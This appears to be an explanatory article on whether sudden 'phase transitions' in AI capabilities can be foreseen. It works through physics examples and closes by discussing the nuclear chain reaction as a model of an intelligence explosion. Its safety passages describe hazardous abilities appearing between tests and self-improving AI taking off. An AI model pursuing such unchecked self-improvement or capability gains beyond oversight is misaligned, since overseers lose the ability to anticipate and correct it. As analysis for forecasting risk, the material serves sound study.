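# Phase-transition and emergence arguments in AI safety

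## What physics means by phase transition, critical point and emergence

Phase-transition arguments in AI safety are arguments that an advanced AI system's abilities or behaviour will change suddenly at some threshold and catch its developers unprepared. The vocabulary of phase transitions, critical points, tipping points and emergence comes from physics, which studies changes such as water freezing at one temperature and iron losing its magnetism at another. Some writers use these terms strictly, while others use them as a vivid way of saying "all at once". Strict use brings in a body of mathematics that does not always support the conclusion the writer wanted.

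A recent version of the argument appears in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The survey argues that phase transitions "undermine our ability to forecast what the model will develop". If a hazardous ability can appear after a small increase in a model's size or training time, then finding no sign of it halfway through training gives only limited assurance about the finished model, and curves fitted to smaller models give limited insight into larger ones.

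Phase-transition arguments in AI safety often combine the claims that a change is sudden, that nobody can foresee it, and that safety measures fail when it comes. These claims are separate, because each can be true without the others. Water freezes suddenly, but at a known temperature, so people can insulate their pipes beforehand. A dam can weaken gradually for years without anybody noticing. A safety measure can fail without any transition because somebody designed it badly. Evidence for one claim is therefore not yet evidence for the others, and much of the trouble with terms borrowed from physics is that a single term seems to imply all three.

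Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous. But their point about testing does require the change to be quick compared with the gap between two tests. This is a weaker condition than discontinuity, and whether it holds depends on the testing schedule as much as on the model.

### Training, loss and scale

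A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. In training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that came next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this across trillions of words.

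The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For a single word, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average over a large body of unseen text is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. After pretraining, developers train the model further on instructions and graded answers to make it useful and well behaved. Scale means the number of parameters and the amount of text and computing power used in training. Loss falls so regularly with scale that researchers fit curves to it, called scaling laws, and use them to estimate a large model's loss before training it.

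A capability is something the model can do, such as adding three-digit numbers or finding a flaw in a program. Researchers usually measure it as the share of test questions the model gets right. Capabilities are only loosely connected to loss, because loss averages over everything in the text and a sudden gain in one rare skill hardly changes it. Barez and colleagues describe this pattern as smooth improvement on average with sharp changes on many individual tasks. Some researchers call an ability "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models and appears unexpectedly in larger ones, a usage that has its own literature and disputes.

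### Sharp transitions and smeared ones

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the large-scale state of a system at a definite value of some condition. The control parameter is the condition being varied, and the order parameter is the quantity that distinguishes the two phases. For a piece of iron, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is magnetisation, which measures how closely the tiny magnets inside the metal line up. Above about 770 °C they point in random directions and magnetisation is zero, but below that temperature they begin to align.

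Iron's magnetic transition is continuous. As the metal cools, its magnetisation grows from zero, steeply at first but without skipping any values. The temperature at which this growth starts is the critical point, though people also use the phrase loosely for any threshold. Boiling is a first-order transition, which means the state jumps. At 100 °C and ordinary pressure, a litre of water becomes about 1,600 litres of steam, with no stable state in between.

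First-order transitions are also often delayed. Very pure water, left undisturbed, can stay liquid many degrees below 0 °C because ice needs a seed to grow from, and a tap on the bottle may be enough to start it freezing. Physicists call this persistence of the old state, after it is no longer the favoured one, metastability. Because of it, a physicist may know to a fraction of a degree the temperature at which ice becomes favoured and still be unable to predict when a given bottle will freeze.

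Whether a substance's properties jump as it changes from liquid to gas depends on the path it takes. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, points out that liquid and gas differ only in degree, and that a path exists between them along which every property changes smoothly. (For water, the path goes around the critical point, at 374 °C and about 218 times atmospheric pressure.) Some materials, including glasses, acquire new properties on cooling through a smooth crossover, with no discontinuity. A jump is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for something qualitatively new to appear.

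A transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size. In a finite system, the large-scale quantities come from sums of finitely many smooth terms, and no such sum has a true corner or step in it. Real transitions are therefore rounded, meaning that the change spreads over a range of the control parameter, and this range narrows as the system grows. The rounding is too small to notice in a glass of water, which holds roughly 10²⁵ molecules, but it is obvious in a system of a few thousand parts. Anyone who claims a phase transition in the strict sense should be able to say what grows towards infinity.

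### The giant cluster in a random network

A random network has a transition simple enough to work out in full. Take a large number n of nodes and link pairs of them at random, each pair with the same small probability p. Each node then has on average c = p(n − 1) links, which is approximately pn for large n. A cluster is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links. The network has only tiny clusters when there are few links, but a single cluster contains most of the nodes when there are many. *On the Evolution of Random Graphs* (Erdős and Rényi, 1960) works out what happens in between.

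Here the control parameter is c, which takes the place of temperature or pressure and, as *Introduction to graphs* notes, is a feature of the network's own structure. The order parameter is S, the share of all nodes that belong to the largest cluster as n goes to infinity. The physicist Newman still calls the result a phase transition in *Random graphs as models of networks*: "Erdős and Rényi didn't call it that, but that's what it is."

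A short derivation, close to one in *How to calculate the main characteristics of random graphs*, goes like this. Suppose that a giant cluster exists and holds Sn nodes. Pick any node. It lies outside the giant cluster only if it has no link to any of those Sn nodes. The chance that it misses one particular node is 1 − p, or about 1 − c/n, so the chance that it misses all of them is

(1 − c/n)^(Sn),

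which tends to exp(−cS) as n grows. But the chance that a randomly picked node lies outside the giant cluster is also 1 − S, simply because S is the share inside. Setting the two equal gives

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

(The argument treats the giant cluster as equally large with or without the node in question, which does no harm when n is large.)

S = 0 always satisfies this equation. Whether there is a second solution depends on c, which *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) shows by plotting both sides against S. The left-hand side is a straight line of slope 1. The right-hand side is a curve that also starts at zero, with slope c, and then flattens. If c is 1 or less, the curve stays below the line and they meet only at zero. If c is greater than 1, the curve first rises above the line, then flattens and crosses it once more. The value of S at this second crossing gives the size of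 the giant cluster. The threshold is therefore c = 1, an average of one link per node.

At c = 0.9 the solution is S = 0. At c = 1.1 it is about 0.18, at 1.5 about 0.58, and at 2 about 0.80. Calculating these numbers requires only the rule by which the links form, not measurements of any network.

Spencer, in *The Giant Component*, explains why the second crossing is the one that counts, even though zero remains a solution, by following the links outward from a single node. The node has c neighbours on average, and each of those has about c further neighbours, like generations of a family. When c is below 1, the process dies out, and the cluster has 1/(1 − c) nodes on average. When c is above 1, the process may continue until it has reached a large share of the nodes and new ones become hard to find. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied the same equation in the 1870s, in a problem about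 the extinction of surnames. They found only the zero solution and wrongly concluded that every surname must eventually disappear.

Spencer describes a computer simulation with a million nodes that closely matches the prediction. After 400,000 random links (c = 0.8), the largest cluster had 168 nodes. After 600,000 (c = 1.2), it had 309,433, which is within two per cent of the roughly 314,000 given by the equation (S = 0.314).

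Whether this change looks sudden depends on what one plots. The giant cluster's share of the network, S, grows continuously from zero. Just above the threshold it is roughly 2(c − 1), so at c = 1.01 it is about two per cent. The number of nodes in the largest cluster changes abruptly, from order log n below the threshold to n^(2/3) at it and n above it. Erdős and Rényi called this a "double jump" and counted it among the most striking facts about random graphs.

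Warning signs also depend on what is measured. S stays at zero until c passes 1, so tracking it gives no warning. The average size of the cluster around a random node climbs from 10 at c = 0.9 to 100 at c = 0.99, so somebody who tracks it can tell that a change is coming.

Finite-size rounding is also visible here. For n nodes, the transition spreads over a window in c whose width shrinks only as n^(−1/3). Spencer reports a run with 100,000 nodes in which the two largest clusters held about 2,500 and 1,850 nodes when c was 1.04. By the time c reached 1.065, they had merged, and the largest cluster had about 9,100. Inside the window, chance determines which clusters merge and when, so the theory gives only probabilities, while outside it the theory gives the outcome almost with certainty. So even in this best case, the calculation locates a finite network's transition only to within a narrow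 band, though it also gives the band's width.

Small changes to the rules alter the character of the transition. If the odds are weighted strongly enough towards networks with many separate clusters, the transition becomes first-order, meaning that at the threshold the network has either a giant cluster or only tiny ones, each with positive probability, and never anything in between. In another variation, a computer draws two candidate links at random at each step and keeps the one that would join the smaller clusters, as measured by the product of their sizes. This delays the giant cluster to about c = 1.77, where simulations strongly suggested a jump to about 0.6 of the network. Spencer reported this with the caution that nobody had a proof, and in 2011 the mathematicians Oliver Riordan and Lutz Warnke proved that the transition is continuous. The growth is so steep that it looked like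 a jump in networks of the size people could simulate, so an apparent discontinuity in a graph of a finite system may not be real.

Transitions in very different systems can have the same critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities behave close to the critical point. Physicists call this universality. In the random network, S grows as the first power of the distance from the threshold, so that exponent is 1. Spencer notes the same exponent for clusters on regular grids of nineteen or more dimensions. Certain magnets and liquids also share exponents, even though their critical temperatures are unrelated.

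The location of the threshold is not universal. Newman gives the condition for networks in which nodes differ in their number of links by design, and it depends on the whole distribution of links, not only the average. For example, two networks can both average one link per node. In one, every node has exactly one link, so the network consists only of isolated pairs. In the other, nine nodes in ten have no links and the tenth has ten, and those well-connected nodes form a giant cluster among themselves. The two networks are on opposite sides of the transition despite having the same average. A theorist who shows that some change in an AI system belongs to a well-understood class of transitions may have learned the shape of the curve near the threshold, but locating the threshold also requires the details of that system.

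### Emergence, weak and strong

The physicist's case for emergence goes back to *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson accepted the reductionist view that all ordinary matter obeys a few known laws, but he denied that someone who can reduce everything to simple laws can necessarily start from those laws and reconstruct the world. In his view, each level of complexity brings new properties, and understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. He therefore did not consider chemistry "just applied" physics, even though it obeys the laws of physics.

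His examples involve symmetry. In an ammonia molecule, a nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of hydrogens. It flips to the other side and back about thirty billion times a second, so over time the molecule favours neither side, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has measured flipping in phosphorus trifluoride, though theory implies that it would happen in time. A sugar molecule of some forty atoms keeps its handedness permanently. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the sugar has a fixed handedness that the laws alone do not single out. This change is also gradual, with flipping becoming rarer as the molecules get larger until it makes no sense to expect it.

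Anderson thought that very large systems undergo mathematically sharp transitions, and he saw the limit of infinite size as essential to describing them. He also gave the best-known example of how little the fundamental laws may help in predicting a system's behavior. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals, for thirty years before anyone explained it.

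McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the whole has but its individual parts lack. In McKenzie's account, discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany emergence, but nobody has shown that either is necessary or sufficient for it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) treat emergence as centrally a matter of finding a new, smaller description that still predicts. For example, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and bulk motion without tracking its molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt, and they complain that AI researchers who equate it with surprising jumps in test scores have lost Anderson's point.

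Philosophers distinguish two kinds of unpredictability, and the difference matters a good deal for forecasting. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He calls it weakly emergent when those truths are merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. Mark Bedau's influential 1997 account, which *Strengthening Weak Emergence* discusses, ties weak emergence to computation, since the high-level behaviour can be derived by simulating the system. The stock example of strong emergence comes from the philosopher C. D. Broad. In a 1925 passage that *Emergence's Collapse Problem* quotes, he held that no knowledge of sodium and chlorine in isolation, however complete, would let anyone deduce the properties of common salt. The example has weakened since then, because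 quantum mechanics arrived within a few years and chemists now calculate many properties of salt from its electrons and nuclei.

A language model's outputs look like a clear case of weak emergence. The model runs on ordinary computers, and anyone with its parameters could in principle repeat the arithmetic step by step. A developer could find out what a model ten times larger will be able to do by simulating its training, but that simulation would be the full training run, and the ability would exist by the end of it. A forecaster needs a shortcut for training like the equation S = 1 − exp(−cS) for random networks. Knowing that a system is weakly emergent isn't enough to determine whether such a shortcut exists.

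### Questions for a borrowed transition

Any claim of a phase transition outside physics first needs to identify what varies. Krakauer and colleagues object that "scale" in language models is nothing like temperature, because the single axis on the graph combines an enormous, interdependent body of text with a network whose parameters all change together. The objection is fair, though a developer can partly address it by fixing the training recipe and varying only the computing power. Any threshold found this way is specific to that recipe, and a better mix of data may move it.

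A claim that a phase transition has occurred also needs to specify which quantity changes and how the sharpness of the change is measured. Test scores, loss and structures inside the network are all candidates for the order parameter, and the random network shows that the same event can look gradual in one quantity and explosive in another. Physicists naturally measure sharpness against the size of the system. For a safety team, the natural comparison is the interval between tests, because a smooth rise that fits between two tests will do as much harm as a jump.

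The last question is whether anyone knew the location beforehand. McKenzie distinguishes whether a property can be deduced from its parts from the historical question of whether anyone predicted it before it appeared. The historical question is the one that matters for safety, because a derivation made after the event protects nobody. Erdős and Rényi derived their threshold with pencil and paper. In AI training, there is little evidence of such advance prediction so far. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for early-warning signs inside networks is retrospective, because researchers studied the finished mechanism and then searched saved copies of the model for its beginnings.

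## Physical transitions predicted in advance and transitions that came as surprises

The threshold of the random network can be derived in a few lines of algebra, but not every phase transition can be predicted this way. Physicists have found some critical points exactly, but they know others only from simulation, and they discovered several important transitions by accident in the laboratory. For some artificial systems, they have proved that no general method of finding the transitions exists. Developers concerned with safety therefore cannot assume that, if a change in an AI system is a phase transition, they could calculate its critical point in advance.

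### The Ising magnet

Physicists usually test ideas about phase transitions on the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each point on a grid has a tiny magnet, called a spin, that points either up or down. Two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way. Heat disrupts this alignment, so the behaviour depends only on the ratio K = J/(k_B T), where J is the strength of the interaction between neighbours, T is the temperature and k_B is a constant that converts temperature into energy. At high temperatures, K is small and the spins point at random. At low temperatures, most spins point the same way, which gives the grid a net magnetisation.

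The quickest estimate of the critical point comes from mean-field theory, which pretends that each spin feels only the average of its neighbours. If a spin has z neighbours and each has the average value m, then its own average works out as tanh(zKm). But every spin is also somebody's neighbour, so

m = tanh(zKm).

This equation behaves like the one for the giant cluster. The right-hand side starts with slope zK and then flattens, so a non-zero solution exists only if zK is greater than 1. The predicted critical temperature, in units of J/k_B, is therefore z, which is 2 for a chain of spins, 4 for a square grid and 6 for a cubic grid.

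All three predictions are wrong. The square grid's critical temperature is about 2.269. The cubic grid's is about 4.512, which mean-field theory overestimates by about 33%, as *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice* (2026) notes. A chain has no transition above absolute zero, because heat always breaks up its long-range order. The theory fails because it ignores how neighbouring spins fluctuate together. Similar reasoning worked for the random network because short loops of links are rare there, so a node's neighbours are almost independent of one another. An approximation that gives the exact threshold in one system can therefore misplace it in another, or predict a transition that never happens.

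Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found the exact critical temperature of the square grid in 1941, before anyone had solved the model. They compared two ways of summing over all possible arrangements of the spins. One way is to describe an arrangement by the walls between regions of up and down spins. These walls form closed loops, and each unit of wall multiplies the arrangement's weight by exp(−2K). The other way is to expand the sum in powers of tanh K. The terms that survive also correspond to closed loops, with a factor of tanh K for each unit of length. Apart from a smooth factor, then, the sum for a magnet with ratio K equals the sum for a magnet with a different ratio K*, where

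exp(−2K*) = tanh K.

This rule pairs every high temperature with a low one. If the magnet has only one critical point, that point must be its own partner, so exp(−2K) = tanh K. Writing x for exp(−2K) turns tanh K into (1 − x)/(1 + x), and the condition becomes x² + 2x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x = √2 − 1, which gives

T = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269.

Kramers and Wannier had to assume there was only one critical point. Lars Onsager made this assumption unnecessary in 1944 by calculating the magnet's free energy exactly. According to *Scale invariance, fractal dynamics, and critical exponents at the phase transition* (2026), earlier theories could explain why a critical point exists but were too imprecise to describe what happens close to it.

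In three dimensions, the walls between up and down regions are surfaces instead of loops, so the two sums no longer match and the trick fails. Onsager's method fails too. *Percolation in the three-dimensional Ising model* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the three-dimensional model lacks the algebraic structures that make the two-dimensional one solvable. Nobody had found an exact solution by late November 2026, when Qiu reviewed what was known in *Upper and lower bounds for the critical point* (2026). The best value, K = 0.221654626 with an uncertainty of 5 in the last digit, comes from simulations of grids with up to 1,024 spins along each side, or about a billion in all.

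Mathematicians can prove much less. One way to get a bound is an argument that Michael Fisher published in 1967. The correlation between two distant spins is at most a sum over all the paths that connect them without crossing themselves, where each step contributes a factor of tanh K. The number of such paths grows by a factor of at most about 4.73 per step. If tanh K is less than 1/4.73, longer paths contribute less in total, so distant spins are independent and the grid cannot be magnetised. (A family tree dies out below the threshold of the random network for a similar reason.) Qiu sharpened this argument, combined it with a different one for the magnetised side, and checked the inequalities with exact computer arithmetic. The resulting bounds put the critical temperature between about 4.36 and 4.62. Mathematicians had proved that there is only one transition, and that it is continuous,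 long before they could prove its location to within a few per cent.

Percolation has a similar mix of exact and simulated thresholds. Suppose each square of a very large grid is black with probability p. When p is small, the black squares form small islands, but above a threshold of about 0.593, a single island stretches across the grid. This is site percolation. In bond percolation, each link between neighbouring grid points is kept with probability p, and a symmetry argument much like that of Kramers and Wannier shows that the threshold is exactly 1/2. Site percolation on a triangular grid also has a threshold of exactly 1/2. Site percolation on a square grid lacks this symmetry, and researchers were still quoting a simulated value for its threshold in April 2026.

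That value appears in *Percolation Critical Probability of Aperiodic Smith Hat tile(1, √3)* (2026), which concerns a tile that covers the plane without the pattern ever repeating. Before relying on their program for the new tiling, the researchers tested it on grids with known thresholds. It returned 0.500000 for both of the exact cases above and 0.592746 for the square-grid site problem. For most purposes, six correct digits are as good as a formula. The simulation is trustworthy because the rule is completely known, each run takes little compute, and the program can be checked against solved cases.

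### Superconductors, expected and unexpected

Predicting a transition in a real material is a harder test than predicting one in the Ising model. One example is superconductivity, which begins when a material cools below its critical temperature. In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, and physicists have had a theory of this since 1957. Given a crystal's structure, they can calculate how its atoms vibrate and how strongly the electrons respond, and then estimate the critical temperature. Light atoms vibrate fast, which helps raise that temperature, so theorists have long been interested in compounds rich in hydrogen.

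Hydrogen sulfide is a popular example of a successful prediction. In the usual story, theorists predicted in 2014 that it would superconduct at around 200 K when compressed, and experimenters then found superconductivity at 203 K (−70 °C). Mikhail Eremets, who led the experiments, disputes this chronology in *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure* (2019).

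*The metallization and superconductivity of dense hydrogen sulfide* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2014) predicted a critical temperature of about 80 K at some 1.6 million atmospheres. Eremets and his student Alexander Drozdov set out to test this prediction, and within a month they had measured about 60 K, which seemed to fit. They then raised the pressure further, and the critical temperature climbed to 150 K. When they compressed samples in the cold and then warmed them to room temperature, it reached almost 200 K. No theory had led them to expect this, and they spent about eight months making the result reproducible. While they were writing it up, in November 2014, a second group of theorists published a calculation of about 200 K for H₃S, a compound with more hydrogen. Eremets regards the close agreement as partly luck, since the calculation relied on approximations that later proved too crude.

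Drozdov, Eremets and colleagues then reported the 203 K measurement in *Conventional superconductivity at 203 K at high pressures* (2015). They concluded that hydrogen sulfide, H₂S, breaks down under pressure and that the sulfur takes up more hydrogen, most likely forming H₃S. The original forecast was probably quite good for H₂S itself, because it matches the results from samples that stayed cold. It failed because the sample was no longer H₂S by the time of the record measurement.

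Other predictions have succeeded more cleanly. Theorists proposed a calcium hydride, CaH₆, in 2012, and experimenters confirmed about ten years later that it superconducts above 200 K. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested their own prediction for a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen. They had calculated a critical temperature of 296 K at about 2.5 million atmospheres, and measured values between 271 and 298 K in different samples. The resistance fell to zero and magnetic fields lowered the critical temperature, as expected in a superconductor. The samples were too small for the team to check whether they expelled a magnetic field, which Eremets considers the most important sign of superconductivity, so the evidence is less complete than it is for hydrogen sulfide.

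Whether the compound would form was harder to predict than its critical temperature. According to the calculations, it should be stable from about 1.7 million atmospheres upward. But the first attempts, below 2 million atmospheres, failed to produce it, as did about ten more at up to 2.5 million. It formed at around 2.6 million. Song and colleagues leave open whether it can form at lower pressures.

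The discovery of superconductivity in the cuprates was a surprise. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity above 30 K in a ceramic of lanthanum, barium and copper oxide, when the record was 23 K and few people were looking at ceramics. Related materials soon raised the record above 130 K. Physicists knew the particles in these materials and the forces between them, but had no way to work out from these how enormous numbers of strongly interacting electrons would behave. Nearly thirty years later, Drozdov and colleagues still described the superconductivity of the cuprates as unexplained.

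McKenzie argues that experimenters usually discover new states of matter without a prediction to guide them. They found superfluid helium, quasicrystals and the quantum Hall states this way, even though theorists already had the underlying laws. The exceptions include topological insulators, which conduct electricity only at their surfaces, and Bose–Einstein condensates in thin gases, in which huge numbers of atoms share one quantum state. In both cases, theorists could start from particles that do not interact, which made the problem much easier. Nobody predicted any of McKenzie's exceptions by starting from the chemical formula of a particular material. The hydride predictions do start from a formula, but they concern how warm a familiar state can get. Physicists have a much poorer record of predicting that a new kind of state exists.

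### Supercooled water

Water's freezing point is no mystery, but as the example of the undisturbed bottle showed, knowing it does not settle when a given bottle will freeze. The theory of nucleation explains why. Suppose that a ball of ice with radius r forms by chance in water below 0 °C. Ice is now the favoured state, so the ball's volume lowers the energy. But molecules at its surface fit badly with both the ice and the water, which raises the energy. The net cost is

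ΔG = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g,

where γ is the cost per unit of surface and g is the gain per unit of volume. For a small ball the surface term is larger, so the ball tends to melt again. Only a ball with a radius of more than 2γ/g tends to grow. To get that far, it has to cross an energy barrier of height 16πγ³/(3g²). Close to the freezing point, g is roughly proportional to the number of degrees below zero, so the barrier at −5 °C is about four times as high as at −10 °C.

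Random motion of the molecules occasionally carries a seed over the barrier. If this happens at a rate R per unit of volume, the probability that a volume V of water has frozen by time t is

1 − exp(−RVt).

Radioactive decay follows the same law. A bottle that has stayed liquid all day is no closer to freezing than one that has just reached the same temperature. A physicist who knows the freezing rate R can say roughly how many bottles out of a thousand will freeze in the next hour, but not which ones. In practice R is hard to know, because dust and scratches in the glass lower the barrier by different amounts in different bottles. The uncertainty about timing is limited, because at about −38 °C the barrier is so low that even tiny droplets of pure water freeze almost at once.

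### Proofs that no general method exists

The critical points so far have been hard to find for practical reasons, or because nobody has had the right idea. Some systems have a deeper obstacle, the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a physicist can design a material whose state depends on whether a program stops, then no general method can predict the state of every such material.

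*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008), a deliberate reply to Anderson's essay, shows how an infinite Ising grid can carry out a computation. The grid is a repeating pattern of small blocks of spins that act as logic gates. If the spins along one edge of a block are fixed, the spins along the opposite edge give the gate's output when the block is in its lowest-energy state. Each row of blocks represents the next step of the computation, and an external magnetic field along the first row sets the input, so the lowest-energy state of the whole grid is a complete record of the computation. The grid also contains "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are either all up or all down depending on a single bit, so that the outcome of the computation affects the magnetisation of the entire grid. No method can calculate the magnetisation of every such grid, because it would solve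 the halting problem.

This result concerns magnetisation and several other large-scale properties of grids at absolute zero, not critical temperatures. Gu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary three-dimensional Ising model may have no known formula because none exists. Their proof does not show this, since it applies to an infinite family of specially designed grids, and the ordinary model is a single uniform one. A quantity with no formula can still be computed, as the nine decimal places from simulation show.

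*Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams* (Bausch, Cubitt and Watson, 2019) comes closer to the question of where a transition lies. A phase diagram shows which phase a material is in at each value of its control parameters. The paper constructs a two-dimensional quantum material with one continuous control parameter, φ. At absolute zero, the material is in one of two phases, and its order parameter is exactly 1 in one phase and 0 in the other. The interactions between neighbouring particles make the lowest-energy state encode a quantum computation, which runs a program with the digits of φ as input. The material is in one phase if the program eventually stops and in the other if it never does. So no general procedure can draw the phase diagram, even from a complete description of every interaction.

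The undecidable values of φ make up a nonzero share of the range, and each phase occupies whole intervals. Earlier constructions of this kind had interactions that changed abruptly as the parameter varied, so it was unclear whether they had a meaningful phase diagram. In this one, the interactions vary smoothly, as they would if someone slowly increased a magnetic field.

Physicists can still predict ordinary transitions because these theorems only rule out a method that works for every system, and physicists need answers about particular materials, such as iron or a specific hydride. Bausch and colleagues stress that their material is highly artificial. Each of its particles has an unnaturally large number of possible states, and no arrangement of them can satisfy all the interactions at once. No one knows whether anything like this happens in a natural material. Physicists may well be able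 to determine the phase rigorously for many common models, and they have already done so for some simple families of models.

Physicists often simulate a small piece of material, then a larger one, and assume that the trend continues to infinite size. In the constructed materials, a piece can appear to be in one phase up to some enormous size and then switch to the other without warning, and no general method can calculate the size at which this happens. Bausch, Cubitt and others had already described such switches in much simpler models in 2018. Anyone who extrapolates from small systems to large ones therefore needs a reason beyond a smooth trend to think that the small ones already show the relevant behaviour.

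### Critical slowing down

Even when nobody can calculate where a transition lies, there may be signs that it is close. The best-known sign is critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, brought it to wide attention and covered systems ranging from lakes to the climate and financial markets. The system's state is like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a valley after a small push. As some transitions approach, the valley gets flatter and the ball takes longer to return.

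Let x be the distance of the ball from the bottom and let λ be the rate at which it returns, so that without disturbances x shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt). Suppose that somebody measures x at regular intervals of length Δt and that random shocks keep arriving. Then each measurement is the last one times a factor α, plus a new shock:

x(next) = αx + shock, with α = exp(−λΔt).

The factor α is also the correlation between one measurement and the next, known as the autocorrelation. If the shocks are independent and have variance σ², the variance v of x has to satisfy v = α²v + σ², which gives

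v = σ²/(1 − α²).

When λΔt is 1, the autocorrelation is 0.37 and the variance is 1.2σ². At 0.1 they are 0.90 and 5.5σ², and at 0.01 they are 0.99 and 50σ². The shocks stay the same size, but their effects fade more slowly and so accumulate. An observer can see both numbers rise in the measurements without knowing the equations that govern the system.

These signs show that the system is getting less stable, but not when it will tip. In a common type of tipping point, λ falls as the square root of the remaining distance to that point, and much of the slowing therefore comes late. The signs can also be false alarms, because variance rises if the shocks get bigger and autocorrelation rises if each shock lasts longer, even when the valley has not changed.

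A more serious problem is that some transitions give no such sign. A strong enough shock can throw the ball over a ridge into the next valley even if the valley it leaves is as steep as ever. Because λ has not changed, the variance and autocorrelation show no trend. Supercooled water held at −10 °C is an example. Its temperature is constant, and small disturbances die away as quickly as they did an hour earlier, until a seed of ice happens to grow large enough for the water to freeze.

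First-order transitions can happen with little warning because the old state is still stable against small disturbances when the new one becomes favoured. The old state loses that stability only much further along, at the point where it ceases to exist. A system with very little noise might stay in the old state until then, recovering more slowly from disturbances as it gets closer, but a noisy one usually jumps earlier. If the control parameter changes faster than the system can recover from shocks, the transition may be over before anyone has enough measurements to see a trend. A lack of warning signs is therefore weak evidence of safety unless there is some reason to expect a gradual loss of stability.

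### What advance prediction requires

The successful predictions all started with a known control parameter, which was K for the Ising magnet, the probability p for percolation, and temperature at a given pressure for the hydrides. But in hydrogen sulfide, the critical temperature also depended on whether the sample had been warm, which took the experimenters months to establish.

The forecaster also needs a correct model of the parts and how they interact. The model may be a simple rule, as in percolation, or a quantum-mechanical calculation for a particular crystal. The 80 K prediction for hydrogen sulfide used a sound model of the interactions but the wrong chemical composition.

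To predict a transition, theorists must first define the order parameter they will calculate. Magnetisation and electrical resistance were familiar long before anyone predicted these transitions. If nobody has imagined the kind of phase that will appear, a theorist with perfect equations and unlimited computing power would still not know which quantity to calculate. This is one reason so many of the new states on McKenzie's list came as surprises. AI developers face the same difficulty, because they can test for an ability or a form of misbehaviour only once somebody has thought of it.

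Finally, predicting a transition requires a method for deriving it from the model. Kramers and Wannier used a symmetry, and physicists can simulate the cubic magnet. For the cuprates, physicists knew the laws but had no workable method. The material described by Bausch and colleagues has a known control parameter, exactly specified interactions and a clear order parameter, but no general method for predicting its transition can exist.

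When a full calculation is infeasible, extrapolating from smaller systems may be enough if a theory describes how the measurements should change with size. Enrico Fermi's team did this in 1942, using neutron counts taken as they built the first nuclear reactor layer by layer.

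## The nuclear chain reaction as a model for an intelligence explosion

In AI safety, Fermi's reactor is best known as a model of how machine intelligence might take off. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared this to a nuclear chain reaction in essays he wrote in 2008, during a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In this comparison, self-improvement keeps growing without outside help if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one.

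### The first reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape or disappear into other atoms, and some split more uranium. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one, so N neutrons become

N × k^n

after n generations. As with the clusters of the random network, where c played the part of k, every chain dies out when k is below 1. But uranium atoms occasionally split on their own and start new chains. If they add s neutrons in each generation, the total settles at s/(1 − k), which grows without limit as k approaches 1. At k = 1 the neutron level never settles.

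This formula let Fermi's team predict the critical point. They stacked graphite and uranium bricks in a court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium and measured the neutron level as the pile grew. The inverse of that level is roughly proportional to 1 − k, so it falls to zero at the critical point. They plotted the inverse against the number of layers, with a correction for the pile's size, and extended the line to zero to find the layer at which the pile would go critical.

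*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts that Fermi's pile became large enough to sustain a chain reaction between layers 56 and 57. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept it below critical while the team finished layer 57. On 2 December 1942 Fermi had the last rod pulled out in steps. Each time, the neutron level rose and then levelled off, once where Fermi had predicted on the chart. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the level would keep climbing. The level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

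The neutron level was almost the same a few seconds after the multiplication factor k passed 1 as it was a few seconds before, and its growth rate rose continuously from zero. In the long run, however, the level kept rising instead of levelling off as it had before.

The reported value of k was 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations, since 1.0006^1155 ≈ 2. In a graphite pile, a neutron that comes straight from a splitting atom lasts only about a thousandth of a second, so 1,155 generations of such neutrons would take little more than a second. The doubling took two minutes because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons are delayed. They come from the later breakdown of fission fragments, on average about 13 seconds after the atom splits. Rare as they are, they raise the average length of a generation to roughly

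0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.086 seconds,

which gives a doubling time of about 100 seconds, not far from the one reported.

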